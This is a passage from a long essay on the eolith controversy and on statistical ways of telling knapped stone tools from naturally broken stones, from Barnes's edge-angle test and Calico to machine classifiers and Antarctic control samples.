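*Toujours les éolithes* replied to Marcellin Boule, a professor of palaeontology in Paris, who had just described chipped flints from a cement works near Mantes. The works used revolving metal rakes to mix chalk and clay with water in a tank. Flint nodules in the chalk went round with the mixture for 29 hours, knocking against one another. A naturalist named Laville had noticed that some came out looking like hammerstones, and he could not tell them from Belgian specimens that Rutot had sent to Paris. Boule argued that torrents could have battered flints in much the same way.

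Rutot answered that a machine was not equivalent to a torrent, and asked why nobody had collected eoliths from any of France's many torrents. He also said that many eoliths showed no sign of rolling and came from beds where the flint had never moved. He added that nobody concludes from machine-made lace that people never made lace by hand.

The comparison with lace is partly fair, because a machine that can make eoliths does not prove that people never made them. But there is plenty of other evidence for lacemakers, whereas the supposed makers of eoliths were known only from the eoliths. The flints at Mantes showed that undirected battering could produce at least some of the evidence for these makers. Rutot's other objections were stronger, but they counted specifically against rolling water and did not exclude pressure, which can chip a stone that has hardly moved.

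Warren was already studying pressure, and in 1905 he described experiments in which he pressed flints together. He also listed six natural processes that might make eoliths, giving special attention to the foundering of gravel, which sinks and shifts when the chalk beneath it dissolves. He made casts of Kentish eoliths with their chips back in the positions where he had found them, to show that movement in the subsoil had detached the chips. In a later experiment he fixed pebbles to the bottom of a weighted sled and dragged it over flints held in a wooden frame, and the pebbles chipped the flints' projecting edges.

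Warren concluded that the different kinds of eolith reflected local geology rather than stages of culture. He argued that if people had made eoliths, older deposits should contain more primitive ones, whatever forces had acted on the gravel. He did not find this pattern.

The Abbé Henri Breuil, a French prehistorian, supplied the field evidence that Rutot had asked for. In *Sur la présence d'éolithes à la base de l'Éocène parisien* (1910), he reported chipped flints from Belle-Assise, an estate at Clermont, north of Paris. They lay on the chalk at the bottom of a bed of sea sand that geologists now date to more than 55 million years ago. No toolmaker could have left them there, so even the flints that looked worked were natural.

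Breuil took care to exclude recent damage. He dug without metal tools and threw out any flint that a workman's pick might have touched. Old fracture surfaces carried traces of iron or manganese, which fresh breaks lacked. The sharpest edges were intact, so water had not rolled the stones. The pieces of a broken nodule often still lay together. Many flakes had clear bulbs of percussion, and others had what looked like the retouch on a scraper or borer. Three other prehistorians collected similar pieces there, and Victor Commont found more at the same level elsewhere in Picardy.

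These flints also had the features that Rutot thought only a person could produce. Chips had often come off the projecting knobs of a nodule, as if someone had deliberately beaten them down. Where a flint had already split, the flat break acted as a platform, and pressure on it removed a neat row of chips from the other side. The shapes recurred because many nodules had started as rods or flat plates.

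Chipping confined to useful edges has a similar explanation. An edge thin enough to cut with is also thin enough to break under pressure, while a thick part that would be useless to a toolmaker resists chipping. Rutot was right that the scars tended to stop at the thick parts, but this would be expected whether a toolmaker or natural pressure had chipped the stone.

Warren later found a similar site of natural flaking at Grays in Essex, in a bed of flints beneath the Thanet Sand. Pressure in the bed had produced rostro-carinates, as well as flakes that Breuil thought comparable to those at Belle-Assise. Because the bed is far too old for toolmakers, the form of the rostro-carinates found beneath the Red Crag cannot prove that someone made them.

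### Presses, sacks and the limits of experiment

Moir tried to answer these findings with experiments. He filled a letter press with flints and sand, applied pressure, and found that the sand protected the flints. He concluded that pressure could not have flaked stones in a sandy bed. The result may have been correct for his press, but at Belle-Assise broken nodules lay in the ground with their pieces still together.

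Moir shook ten broken flints in a sack to imitate a beach or river. The flakes came off at varying angles, whereas he believed human blows fell at a constant angle. Fred Haward, an engineer who did similar work to Warren's, objected that stones in nature are not confined in sacks. Even Lankester told Moir that a torrent was different from a shaken sack.

The experiment was also too small. If such treatment makes 1 flint in 10,000 look worked, an experimenter who shakes ten flints has a 99.9% chance of seeing none. Moir would therefore almost certainly have failed to produce a convincing tool even if rivers had made every eolith in Suffolk.

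Warren agreed with his opponents that experiments cannot reproduce nature. In *The Foundations of Prehistory* he wrote that they are mainly useful for learning how flint flakes. A useful imitation of natural forces would need very long periods and vast quantities of stone. This limitation weakens Moir's case more than Warren's. If a small press chips a flint convincingly, then pressure can do it, and the much greater forces in the ground have far more chances to do the same. A failed experiment with the press would not rule out that those forces could do it.

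Neither kind of result gives the rate at which natural processes produce such flints, which a likelihood ratio requires. The two sides came close to this point in 1912, when the geologist William Boyd Dawkins confronted Lankester at a Royal Society soirée. Dawkins refused to accept the Suffolk flints unless Lankester could show that nature could not possibly have made them. Lankester called this demand preposterous, and his objection was reasonable, since the same demand would exclude many genuine tools. But he still needed to show that such flints were much more common where people had worked than where they had not.

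Moir also counted both the presence and the absence of a bulb of percussion as evidence that a flint had been knapped. In 1911 a committee of the Prehistoric Society of East Anglia accepted many of his flints partly because they had bulbs. When critics pointed out that others had none, Moir replied that the makers had learnt to strike flint in a way that left a flat surface. He cited modern gunflint makers at Brandon, who do this when they split large blocks. Such makers may have existed. But if a bulb is more likely on a knapped flint than on a natural one, its absence is more likely on a natural flint, so the two cannot both support his case.

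Breuil showed Moir and Lankester his best flints from Belle-Assise, which came from sand far older than any toolmaker. He wrote in a 1913 letter that neither man would call them natural. Moir would not deny that people had made them, and Lankester would say only that pressure had not. Breuil was not a neutral witness, but if his account is right, the two men's judgement gave false positives on naturally chipped flint, the kind of stone they needed to exclude.

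### The collecting error

As Haynes argued about Calico, a big natural deposit will contain some tool-like stones. A collector can keep these and leave the rest. If natural breakage makes 1 flint in 10,000 look worked, someone who examines a million flints will find about 100 convincing specimens even if nobody worked any of them. A visitor who sees only those 100 in a cabinet will find it hard to see how chance could have produced so many, because the collector left the other 999,900 behind.

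Recurring shapes can arise in the same way. If the 100 specimens fall evenly into five shapes, the cabinet will contain about 20 of each, and they will look like five types of tool. Searching another million flints will add about 20 to each type, which will make the collection more impressive but no better as evidence of toolmaking.

Suppose that people had lived there and left another 100 tools among the first million flints. The collector would have 200 specimens instead of 100. The extra 100 would be evidence of people if he knew that the natural rate of look-alikes was exactly 1 in 10,000. If the rate might equally well be 2 in 10,000, all 200 could be natural, and he could not tell whether anyone had been there.

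Edward Harrison watched diggers at three pits on the Kent plateau find at least one supposed eolith for every square foot of surface they uncovered, which he worked out at 27 million per square mile. He thought it beyond belief that even 1% of them, or 270,000, could be tools. Discarding 99.9% would still leave 27,000.

Edward Harrison still believed that people had made a few of the eoliths. One was a half-moon of flint with six well-marked chips along its curved edge and none along the straight one. If six chips fall at random on two equally exposed edges, all six will be on the same edge 1 time in 32, so someone choosing the best from thousands of chipped flints should expect to find many such stones. Harrison accepted that nature had made the great majority of eoliths, so he needed some reason to think that the best ones were human work and not just the best of the natural ones.

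At the Anthropological Institute in about 1905, Harrison handed Warren a pointed eolith that he had found on the plateau, without giving his name. Warren examined it and said that if he ever accepted any eolith, this would be the first. Harrison took this as a near-admission. But the best of a very large number of natural flints would be difficult to reject on sight, and a fair-minded sceptic shown such a stone would probably say much the same thing.

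Selection could also hide evidence that did not fit. In a 1957 letter, the archaeologist O. G. S. Crawford repeated a second-hand story, which he thought came from Benjamin Harrison's son, that Harrison had found many hand-axes in the plateau gravels and concealed them because they would detract from the eoliths. Prestwich, however, had openly discussed the better-made tools found alongside the eoliths and suggested that later people had dropped them. Hand-axes would have shown that toolmakers visited the plateau, but would also have weakened the claim that its gravel contained only the crude work of a much earlier age.

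Lankester saw the danger of selection in other people's work. In 1913 he called it most unscientific that collectors kept fine specimens and threw away simple ones, but his own attention was on rostro-carinates. Moir sorted flints from a single gravel into at least four groups by their colour, surface condition and flaking, and attributed the groups to different races and periods. A person who expects progress can arrange enough varied stones into a progressive series, whether or not anyone made them.

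Breuil also selected his pieces, and he says plainly that the ones he illustrated came from a very large quantity of flint. This did not harm his main argument, because a single convincing piece from such an old deposit is enough to show that nature can make one. But his drawings can't be used to estimate how often nature does so. Warren eventually took the opposite approach at Dovercourt in Essex in the late 1940s, bringing home every stone from ten square feet of the bed beneath the Red Crag, 150 flints in all.

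### Sorting natural flints

The collecting error explains how a person can gather convincing stones that nobody made, but not why people find them convincing. The anthropologist Roy Ellen and his colleague Angela Muthana investigated this with sorting experiments in 2007 and 2008, and reported them in *An experimental approach to understanding the 'eolithic' problem* (2013).

Researchers collected flints from places in Kent known for eoliths, including farmland at Ash where Benjamin Harrison had searched, and treated them as natural. They also borrowed specimens labelled as eoliths from Maidstone Museum. Participants handled the stones and sorted them into groups. One aim, according to the University of Kent's project page, *The Eolithic Controversy as a Problem in the History of Science*, was to compare students' intuitive groupings with the classifications of experts and museums.

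The participants picked out particular forms, and their cultural experience influenced the patterns they saw. Holding a stone and trying out movements with it also helped them work out what it might be for. Ellen and Muthana conclude that bodily action is part of how people think about function.

A stone's fit in the hand is evidence of a maker only if deliberately shaped stones fit much better than natural ones do. Rutot wrote that many of his scrapers had notches on both sides which showed exactly where the user's fingers had gone, but someone who turns over an irregular stone will usually find a comfortable grip.

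The search for functions was just as flexible. The archaeologist John Evans asked Harrison whether it had never struck him that his flints were useless as tools. Harrison replied that some might be "body stones", like those that people in the East Indies and Australasia used to rub hard skin from their feet. As a joke, his friend Worthington Smith sent him a drawing of a "combination shin-scraper" that was also a brickbat. The criticism was fair, because if an investigator can choose any use after looking at the stone, almost every edge will count as a success.

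The experiments show that orderly groups and apparent uses can come from the person sorting the stones. Two collectors may agree about the types only because they have learnt to look for the same things. The experiments do not show that people see tools in every stone, or that they cannot tell real artifacts from gravel.

### How the dispute ended

No single discovery settled the dispute. The evidence from Belle-Assise badly damaged Rutot's case, but in 1920 Breuil himself accepted some of Moir's flints, though he still rejected the rostro-carinates. The flints he accepted came from Foxhall Hall, near Ipswich, where Moir had found two layers of flakes in the sand of the Red Crag. The flakes did not touch one another, so they could not have been crushed together where they lay. Breuil also looked for fairly long, flat flakes with a bulb, a trimmed edge and no scratches suggesting that natural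 movement had done the trimming.

Several prominent doubters followed him, and Warren admitted their change of mind had been a severe shock. In 1922 an international commission visited Moir's sites. Its members also looked at Warren's natural flakes from Grays and judged them very different from the Suffolk specimens.

Breuil was right to ask which natural forces could have acted in the sediment. But the sand protected the flakes only after they reached it, so it does not show how they had broken before then. Mark White, an archaeologist who examined the Foxhall flints more recently, saw no evidence of human work in them.

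O'Connor thinks the dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides were answering different questions. Moir and Lankester assumed that the flints were a tool industry, and set about classifying it and tracing its descent. Warren and Haward studied how flint breaks. People who doubted that anyone had made the rostro-carinates were not persuaded by a better series of them, and those already tracing their evolution into hand-axes had little interest in a better account of pressure flaking.

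Alfred Barnes, one of Moir's chief allies, eventually came to agree with Warren after a long study of human and natural flaking, which led to his measurements of whole collections in 1939. He began the study after their last public debate, at the end of which Warren said that time would prove who was right. Warren wrote that a formidable body of opinion still opposed him. Interest in eoliths faded as the search for the earliest toolmakers moved to Africa. The exposure of the Piltdown skull as a forgery in the 1950s further damaged the claims for eoliths, since supposed examples from the same gravel had helped to support the skull.

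Archaeologists now generally regard eoliths as natural. The evidence supports this for the collections as a whole, but it does not establish the origin of every stone in them. Someone may have picked up a naturally chipped flint in Kent, used it once and dropped it without visibly changing its edge. The dispute showed that these flints could not settle whether Britain had toolmakers at the time, or whether it was right to expect the first tools to be crude.

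Archaeologists have since come to use eoliths as a reference sample of natural breakage. Ellen and Muthana note that the 50 geofacts in Peacock's 1991 comparison were a random sample of eoliths from Ash. Peacock assumed they were natural, so his results are not independent evidence that they are. These eoliths are still a demanding test for any supposed mark of human work, because collectors had chosen them for looking like tools.

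## Testing whole collections instead of single stones

In 1939 Alfred Barnes, who had changed sides in the eolith dispute, published a test for collections of chipped stone. He measured the same angle on many flake scars and counted how often it was obtuse. Archaeologists using this method don't have to judge which flints look convincing, but it works only if collectors haven't already selected for those flints.

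### The angle between platform and scar

Barnes measured the angle between a flake scar and its striking platform. On a retouched flake the platform is often the flat underside, and the scars run up the other face from the edge. He counted any angle of 90° or more as obtuse.

Archaeologists can also use the detached flakes, but they look for obtuse angles instead of acute ones. The same crack forms the scar and the inner face of the flake, so the two angles add up to about 180°. Holstrom-Loving therefore expects about 75% of the flakes in a genuine collection to have angles above 90°. At four excavated Italian sites from different periods, over 90% of the flakes did.

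Knappers need acute angles because a crack tends to run parallel to the outer face of the core. If the edge angle is acute, the face slopes inwards below the platform and the crack can come out again, freeing a flake, but if it is obtuse, the core widens below the edge and the crack usually stops inside the stone. Each scar becomes part of the outer face for the next blow, so a knapper who lets the angle reach 90° can't easily continue. An acute edge also cuts better.

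Natural pressure goes on chipping an edge until it is too blunt to break easily, which leaves steep scars.

Barnes found that 18% of the angles he measured on artifacts were obtuse, compared with 72% on eoliths and 75% on other naturally broken flint. He proposed accepting a group of flaked tools as human work if no more than 25% of the angles were obtuse. According to Holstrom-Loving, none of the human industries Barnes measured exceeded that figure, while every natural collection had at least 40% to 50%. The gap is encouraging, but the threshold may not work for deposits unlike those he sampled. Barnes also carried out many flaking experiments but never published them in detail, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum.

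The test needs many scars to be reliable. If 20% of the scars people make are obtuse, a genuine collection with ten scars would have three or more obtuse ones, and so fail, about 32% of the time. With 100 scars, it would fail about 9% of the time. If natural forces make 40% of scars obtuse, a natural deposit with 100 scars would pass about once in 840 tries. These figures assume that the scars are independent of each other.

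### What 100 scars are worth

Suppose an archaeologist measures 100 scars and finds that 20 are obtuse. Assume that knapping leaves 20% of scars obtuse and natural flaking 60%. Each acute scar is then twice as likely under knapping (80% against 40%), and each obtuse scar is three times as likely under natural flaking. A *bit* of evidence is a factor of two in the likelihood ratio, so the total is:

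80 × log₂(0.8 / 0.4) + 20 × log₂(0.2 / 0.6) = 80 − 31.7 ≈ 48 bits

That is about 350 trillion to one in favour of a knapper, but this figure is not credible because the calculation treats the scars as independent.

Scars on the same stone tend to be alike because the stone's shape affects them all. If a slab has square edges, pressure anywhere along them will tend to leave steep scars. Suppose the 100 scars come from 20 stones with five scars each, and the scars on each stone are either all acute or all obtuse. The archaeologist then has only 20 independent observations, 16 acute and four obtuse, and the evidence falls to 9.7 bits, or about 800 to one. Real scars lie somewhere between full independence and full agreement, so the count needs to allow for how closely scars on the same stone agree.

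All the stones in a deposit also share a geological history. Suppose that in 1 natural deposit in 1,000, unusual rock or unusual movement leaves only 20% of scars obtuse. Finding 20% obtuse scars can then never favour a knapper by more than about 1,000 to one, or 10 bits, however many scars the archaeologist measures. Measuring more scars from the same bed gives a more precise percentage for that bed, but the archaeologist has to study other natural deposits to learn how often natural processes produce one that low.

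Selective collecting can remove the evidence altogether. A natural bed might hold 600 obtuse scars and 400 acute ones, each on a separate stone. A collector who keeps every acute piece but only one in six of the obtuse pieces ends up with 400 acute and 100 obtuse. The collection is now 20% obtuse and passes Barnes's test. Anyone who knew how the collector had chosen would expect 20% from either cause, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. A preference for sharp-edged stones would have a similar effect, even if the collector never measured an angle.

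### The Bethlehem cherts

Desmond Clark, an archaeologist who worked mainly in Africa, applied the method to a disputed collection from Bethlehem. In 1934 well-diggers there had found fossil bones 15 metres down in a gravel-filled sinkhole. Later excavations produced bones of elephants and other animals from the beginning of the Pleistocene, along with a lot of broken chert. Gertrude Caton-Thompson looked at the chert briefly and thought some pieces looked so much like Benjamin Harrison's eoliths that people might have worked them.

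Clark (1961), in *Fractured Chert Specimens from the Lower Pleistocene Bethlehem Beds, Israel*, included every specimen the excavators had kept, broken or not. Of the 311 specimens, 180 had a chipped edge with a measurable angle. He recorded an average angle for each edge so that a stone with many small scars would not be counted many times. He then compared the distribution of angles with those of five other collections.

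| Collection | Commonest angles |
|---|---|
| Bethlehem cherts | 80–90° |
| East Anglian eoliths | 80–90° |
| Flints from Lower Eocene beds, older than any toolmaker | 80–90° |
| Late Acheulean flake tools, Kalambo Falls | 55–65° |
| Pebble tools, Kalomo river | 65–75°, with a smaller peak at 82–84° |
| "Kafuan" pebbles, Uganda | 60–70° and 80–90° |

The Bethlehem stones matched the natural ones. The Acheulean tools, which people certainly made, agreed with Barnes's results for sixteen human industries. Clark warned that several of the samples were small and that the comparison showed only a probability.

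The peak at Bethlehem lies just below 90°, so many of the edges there would have counted as acute under Barnes's rule. Clark's comparison of whole distributions used information that a single cut-off discards. It also showed two peaks in the Kafuan collection, supposedly the work of very early toolmakers, which an average would have hidden. The two peaks suggested that the collection was a mixture of natural and deliberate breakage.

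Clark also found support for the idea that continued pressure makes edges steep. The flat pieces of chert had an average angle of 84°, but three pieces with fresh breaks and only slight chipping had angles between 61° and 79°. He thought these had escaped the pressure that blunted the rest. If so, someone using Barnes's test could mistake a lightly crushed natural deposit for human work.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Clark listed several sites where people had certainly made steep-edged tools, including Broken Hill and Olorgesailie in Africa and Clacton in England. But people at those sites had also left plenty of flakes struck from cores. At Bethlehem, only 15 pieces had both a platform and a bulb of percussion, and most of those looked like the result of pressure.

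Clark therefore combined the angles with other evidence. Scars on the same stone were often weathered to different degrees, so they had formed at different times. Few stones had taken a heavy blow, and two of those had been hit near the centre, where a blow would not produce a useful edge. In one clay-filled pipe in the sinkhole, freshly broken chert lay only millimetres from its detached chips, which showed that pressure had been breaking stones there.

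He concluded that all the breakage was natural, though he allowed that someone could have used a naturally sharp piece. This conclusion would hold even if Barnes's threshold were wrong, because the weathering and the chips in the pipe support it independently of the angles.

### The statistics at Calico

The dispute over the Calico site in California was harder to settle because the excavators had already selected the only stones available. Haynes wrote that none of them was as obvious an artifact as a typical hand-axe, and that some stones on the reject piles arguably looked as much like artifacts as those in the catalogue. The supposed tools were also scattered at random through eight to ten feet of gravel. Even if people had made them, a mudflow had since moved them, so their positions were not evidence of a workshop.

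To reduce the bias, Haynes proposed having several specialists separately pick out the stones they would accept without question if they came from a known archaeological site. The stones that a majority chose would count as the artifacts in his proposed comparison of different parts of the gravel.

Archaeologists still use panels of this kind. *On the earliest Acheulean in Britain*, a study of river gravels at Fordwich in Kent, included a stone in its technological analysis only if three experienced analysts all agreed that someone had made it. Requiring agreement reduces false acceptances only if the analysts make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 1 natural stone in 100 and their errors are independent, all three will accept only one in a million. If the same stones fool all of them, the panel will still accept 1 in 100. Analysts who learnt from the same reference collections probably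 share some of their errors.

In 1979 James Duvall and William Venner measured the length, width, thickness and four angles of each stone in a sample from Calico. They compared the results with eight collections of stones knapped by Paleoindians, who were early inhabitants of the Americas and skilled toolmakers. They concluded that the Calico stones had broken naturally and that someone had selected them because they looked like tools, a process they called "form selection".

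Patterson replied in *Comments on a Statistical Analysis of Lithics from Calico* (1980), and he and his colleagues later objected that a comparison with an industry as sophisticated as the Paleoindian one meant little if the Calico people had been much less advanced. This is a good objection, because poor knapping and natural breakage would both differ from Paleoindian work, so the difference alone does not show which of them produced the Calico stones. The comparison needed a sample of crude but genuine tools and another of natural breakage in similar gravel.

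Payen's 1982 study was closer to what was needed because it compared the angles on supposed Calico tools with those produced by both controlled and uncontrolled fracture. He found no statistically significant difference between the Calico angles and those from uncontrolled fracture. Holstrom-Loving reports that the collection failed Barnes's test.

Payen measured every flake angle on each stone in his sample. Treating related scars as separate evidence usually makes a difference look more significant than it is, so this would not explain why he found no significant difference. Confusion over which surface was the platform is a more serious problem. Flaking from one side of a stone can remove the platforms of earlier flakes from the other side, leaving two scars that meet at an edge. The angle between these scars is not the one Barnes described. The lack of a significant difference also does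 not prove that two groups are the same, since a small sample can miss a real difference.

Hardaker objected that both studies had overlooked *bipolar flaking*, in which the knapper rests a stone on an anvil and hits it from above. This splits cobbles at angles close to 90°, and toolmakers were using the technique about 2.5 million years ago. He suspected that Payen's "uncontrolled" series might include bipolar work. If it did, a match with that series would not show that nature had broken the Calico stones.

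If people at Calico did use this technique, the steep angles are much weaker evidence that the stones were not made by people. But the angles are not evidence that they were, because a rock falling on a cobble wedged in gravel has much the same effect. Clark had found pebbles in the Batoka Gorge on the Zambezi that had split naturally in this way and closely resembled supposed tools.

Hardaker's own inventory also gives the explanation little support. It lists 158 bipolar flakes and 130 bipolar cores, about 3% of the roughly 10,000 identified pieces that he did not class as debris. He inspected each stone only quickly, so more may lie unrecognised among the nearly 62,000 pieces of debris. Still, bipolar flaking would have to be much more common than he recorded to explain most of the steep angles.

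Patterson and his colleagues gave a different defence in 1987, after examining 473 flakes from below the surface at Calico. The flakes' platform angles were nearly all acute, 26% had distinct bulbs, and 47% had at least two earlier scars on the outer face. Their sizes also resembled those of flakes from modern knapping. Payen had measured supposed tools rather than these flakes, so both sets of angles could be correct.

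But modern knapping showed only how likely such flakes are if people made them. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often natural breakage in a chert-rich mudflow produces similar flakes, which the 1987 comparison did not establish.

The defenders' best evidence against natural transport was the condition of the edges. Hardaker judged at least 80% of them to be in fairly good shape, which is surprising if the stones had tumbled for miles. He also reported that the excavators had found no pieces broken in place that fitted back together. Dense clusters of fragments were also hard to explain, including one of 525 pieces at a single level of one excavation square. Haynes thought that water could have gathered such pieces, but Hardaker replied that this should have rounded them. These observations count against some of the natural causes Haynes proposed, but they don't rule out every natural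 cause. The fragments in a cluster also can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, since a single event may have produced or gathered them all.

Hardaker answered the objection about form selection by saying that Leakey himself had decided what to keep for roughly the first 55,000 specimens. Leakey's involvement doesn't remove the bias, because an expert looking for tools will also keep stones that resemble them. A more relevant fact is that about 85% of the collection is debris, so the excavators did not keep only the attractive pieces. But we still cannot tell from the collection what proportion of all the chert in the gravel looked worked.

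Hardaker also argued that the critics have to be right about every one of more than 70,000 stones, because a single real artifact would show that people had been there. He is right that one would be enough. But, as with the eoliths, the best specimen has to look more like an artifact than the best of that many natural stones would.

The excavators at Calico thought semicircles of stones might be hearths. A hearth would have been valuable evidence because it would not depend on how the chert broke. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Calico*, a researcher named Boley tested the magnetism of the stones and found that fire had never heated them. This removed one of the few independent reasons for thinking people had been there, though it did not show that the chipped stones were natural.

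### Combining several attributes

A comparison that uses several attributes has to allow for the links between them. For two marks, E₁ and E₂, the exact likelihood ratio is:

P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | N) × P(E₂ | E₁, A) / P(E₂ | E₁, N)

As before, A means that a person knapped the stone and N means that nature broke it. The second fraction compares how often the second mark occurs on knapped stones and on naturally broken ones, counting only stones that already have the first mark.

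Suppose a prominent bulb appears on 60% of knapped flakes and 10% of natural ones, and so do radial lines. Each mark alone has a likelihood ratio of 6, and multiplying them gives 36. But suppose also that 90% of flakes with a prominent bulb have radial lines, whether the flakes are knapped or natural. Once an archaeologist has recorded the bulb, the likelihood ratio for the lines is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. The lines then add no evidence, and the combined ratio is still 6.

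Peacock's 1991 comparison provides samples from which to estimate such links. Seven of his eleven attributes separated the artifacts from the natural flints. If none of the eleven were useful and each had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to be, the average number of false successes would be about half of one, so luck is a poor explanation for seven. But the same stones can't be used both to identify the useful attributes and to get a fair error rate for a classifier that uses them. Measuring that rate would require new stones, preferably from a different deposit.

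Lubinski and colleagues took their natural sample from the Wenas Creek deposit itself, so their comparison accounted for how the local rock breaks, which a reference sample of English flint would not have done. But they had only two disputed flakes, so they could not estimate how often their method would be wrong elsewhere.

### Computer classifiers and unfamiliar rock

A neural network can learn combinations of features without anyone listing the attributes first. Emmitt and colleagues reported that their image classifier scored 100% on 965 test photographs, while the two human analysts scored 99.4% and 94.8% on the same set.

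The test set contained 268 unworked rocks. A classifier that wrongly accepted 1.1% of such rocks would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on all 268. In a gravel where only 1 stone in 1,000 is knapped, that error rate would produce about 11 false artifacts for every real one. The perfect score therefore does not show that the program could reliably pick out artifacts in a natural deposit, even if the rocks there were no harder to classify.

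The mixture of sites is a bigger problem. All the Australian photographs showed artifacts, and only 35 of the 2,901 rocks came from outside New Zealand. Nearly all the New Zealand artifacts were chert, but only 57 of the 2,866 New Zealand rocks were. A rule that classified a stone as an artifact if it was chert, or if it came from Egypt or Australia, would have been right for more than 98% of the images without using any flake scars.

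Emmitt and colleagues knew the program might learn the wrong features. Most of the rocks had white laboratory backgrounds, whereas the artifacts from Egypt and Australia often lay on natural ground, so the team photographed 1,442 of the New Zealand rocks on a tray of sand. This reduced one source of bias, but the rocks and artifacts still differed in rock type. The team did not test the program on a site or a kind of rock that was missing from its training images.

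The labels also limit the result. Archaeologists supplied them after handling most of the objects, so the score measures how well the program reproduced their judgement. Emmitt and colleagues accept that the score alone cannot establish that a person broke a stone. A program trained on Leakey's selections from Calico might learn to repeat them perfectly without showing whether he was right.

*Machine Learning-Based Identification of Lithic Microdebitage* uses machine learning to identify the tiny fragments that knapping leaves in soil. It compares the smallest pieces sieved from modern knappers' debris with soil from an archaeological site. The method could save a great deal of microscope work. However, it is easier to tell knapping debris from soil grains than from flint crushed by a river or a landslide. The soil may also contain some ancient knapping debris, which would then be mislabelled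 as ordinary soil.

A classifier will probably have trouble with types of rock it wasn't trained on. Knapping experiments with several materials have shown that each leaves its own pattern of debris, and that most methods for interpreting debris from obsidian, chert or basalt do not work on quartzite. Archaeologists use those methods to identify how someone worked a stone, not whether anyone did, but the methods rely on many of the same features used to tell artifacts from geofacts. Taipale, Lepers and Rots (2026) found that researchers had rarely used blind tests to check whether the signs of use-wear carry over from one rock to another. They ran one with 22 flake tools in five southern African materials, including quartz. A similar test for artifacts and geofacts would leave all stones of one rock type out of the training set, then test the classifier on both knapped and naturally broken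 pieces of that rock.

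## Natural look-alikes, monkey flakes and disputed sites

To find out how often natural processes produce stones that look knapped, archaeologists need broken stones that nobody could have knapped. People or other primates have lived in most parts of the world for so long that they might have made almost any flake there, so an expert has to decide which stones to count as natural. Eren, Bebber and colleagues (2023), in *Antarctica as a 'natural laboratory'*, object that this is circular, because the point of the sample is to avoid relying on experts' judgement. Breuil avoided the problem at Belle-Assise by studying flints older than any toolmaker, and archaeologists can also avoid it by studying stones from Antarctica, where no primates lived in prehistory.

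### Antarctica as a control

The Polar Rock Repository in Ohio stores nearly 59,000 rock samples from Antarctica and elsewhere. Eren and colleagues requested chert, basalt, obsidian and other rocks that toolmakers use, and quickly found several dozen pieces that someone could mistake for artifacts. A geologist's hammer can detach flakes as a knapper's does, so they left out any piece with recent marks and published only the 14 mentioned earlier. They later added 28 specimens from a British Antarctic Survey collection, taking the same precaution.

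These stones are good evidence that nature can make such shapes, but they do not show how often it does. Geologists chose which rocks to bring home, the archaeologists then asked for the most promising kinds, and nobody recorded what had broken the rocks. Dividing 14 by 59,000 would therefore give a meaningless rate.

Eren and colleagues propose fieldwork to collect the missing data and build a *null model*, a description of the broken stone found where nobody has worked it. The model would include the number of look-alikes in a given area, their shapes and their scar patterns. Archaeologists could then compare a disputed cave or river bed with similar places in Antarctica. Eren and colleagues expect the work to take years, possibly decades.

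Even a complete Antarctic survey would miss some processes that break stones, because Antarctica has no monkeys and no elephants or donkeys to trample gravel. Using Antarctic stones as the baseline for a site in Brazil could make the Brazilian stones look more remarkable than they are.

### How common sharp natural stones are

In their 2025 paper, Eren and colleagues introduced the word *naturalith* for a naturally sharp stone that someone used, or could have used, for cutting. They had seen such stones being produced in several very different places. Near Duqm in Oman, thousands of sharp flakes lay around rounded flint cobbles. Floods had apparently cracked the cobbles while rolling them down the river beds, and temperature changes had then widened the cracks. Many flakes were still in place on their cobbles.

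On the South African coast, waves were flaking quartzite, and one flake was still partly attached to its stone. Waves and rockfalls appeared to be doing the same to basalt at the Giant's Causeway in Northern Ireland. Volcanic rocks on the Homa Peninsula in Kenya break into sharp pieces close to sites where early toolmakers worked. At one of these sites, Sare-Abururu, excavators found, among real stone tools, a cobble that had split naturally into five sharp fragments.

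Animals also produce flakes. In one experiment that Eren and colleagues review, three donkeys had access to quartzite and flint for 52 days, and a mare had access for two days. They trimmed their hooves on the stones and left 15 complete flakes, along with cores and broken pieces. A herd of bison refused to walk over a bed of pebbles, but one or more of them apparently rolled on it and chipped 34 of the pebbles.

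These observations support the claim that archaeologists underestimate natural flakes, but nobody has measured how common naturaliths are. The closest available evidence is an experiment in which researchers left 400 stones on a cold mountain for five years, and frost shattered one. If that rate held, frost would break about 40% of the stones in a thousand years. But a single breakage is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 times lower to five times higher, and a shattered stone may not have a useful edge.

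A sharp stone is also not always misleading. Eren and colleagues criticise the archaeologists Kathy Schick and Nicholas Toth for writing that "misleading stones" are "few and far between". But a stone only has to be able to cut to count as a naturalith, while it needs a platform, a bulb and preferably several earlier scars to mislead an archaeologist. The flakes in Oman could therefore be extremely common even if flakes with all these marks were rare.

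The finding weakens any early claim that rests mainly on sharp edges, because such edges are likely to occur whether or not anyone was there. It also makes it more likely that early hominins had something to cut with before they learnt to knap.

### Tools that nobody made

A hominin who picks up a naturally sharp stone and cuts meat with it has used a tool without making one. The stone is not an artifact, but the hominin chose it for a purpose. Choosing a tool can be as effective as making one, because the sharpest of a thousand natural stones may cut better than a beginner's flake.

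Eren and colleagues think hominins first smashed bones for marrow and cut meat with the sharp splinters, then found that naturally sharp stones cut better, and eventually began knapping, striking stones together to make more of them. Each step is smaller than the leap from having no cutting tools to knapping. This could explain why some of the oldest known knapped tools, such as those from Gona in Ethiopia, already look fairly skilfully made. Their makers may have learnt which edges worked from a long history of using natural ones.

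The shape of a naturalith can't show that anyone used it, so other evidence is needed. Kent State University's *Researchers Suggest New Hypothesis for Hominin Invention of Stone Cutting Tools* says that wear patterns, or traces of plants and animals, on natural edges at sites three to six million years old would support the idea that hominins used them. Cut marks on bone could also help. Archaeologists reported cut marks about 3.4 million years old at Dikika in Ethiopia, and Eren and colleagues argue that a plentiful supply of natural knives makes this claim more plausible. Other researchers dispute that the marks are cuts.

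Eren and colleagues accept that proving naturaliths were common would not prove that knapping began by imitating them. Other researchers think hominins discovered flakes by accident while pounding something else. Several species of monkey produce flakes accidentally in this way.

### Flakes from pounding and nut-cracking

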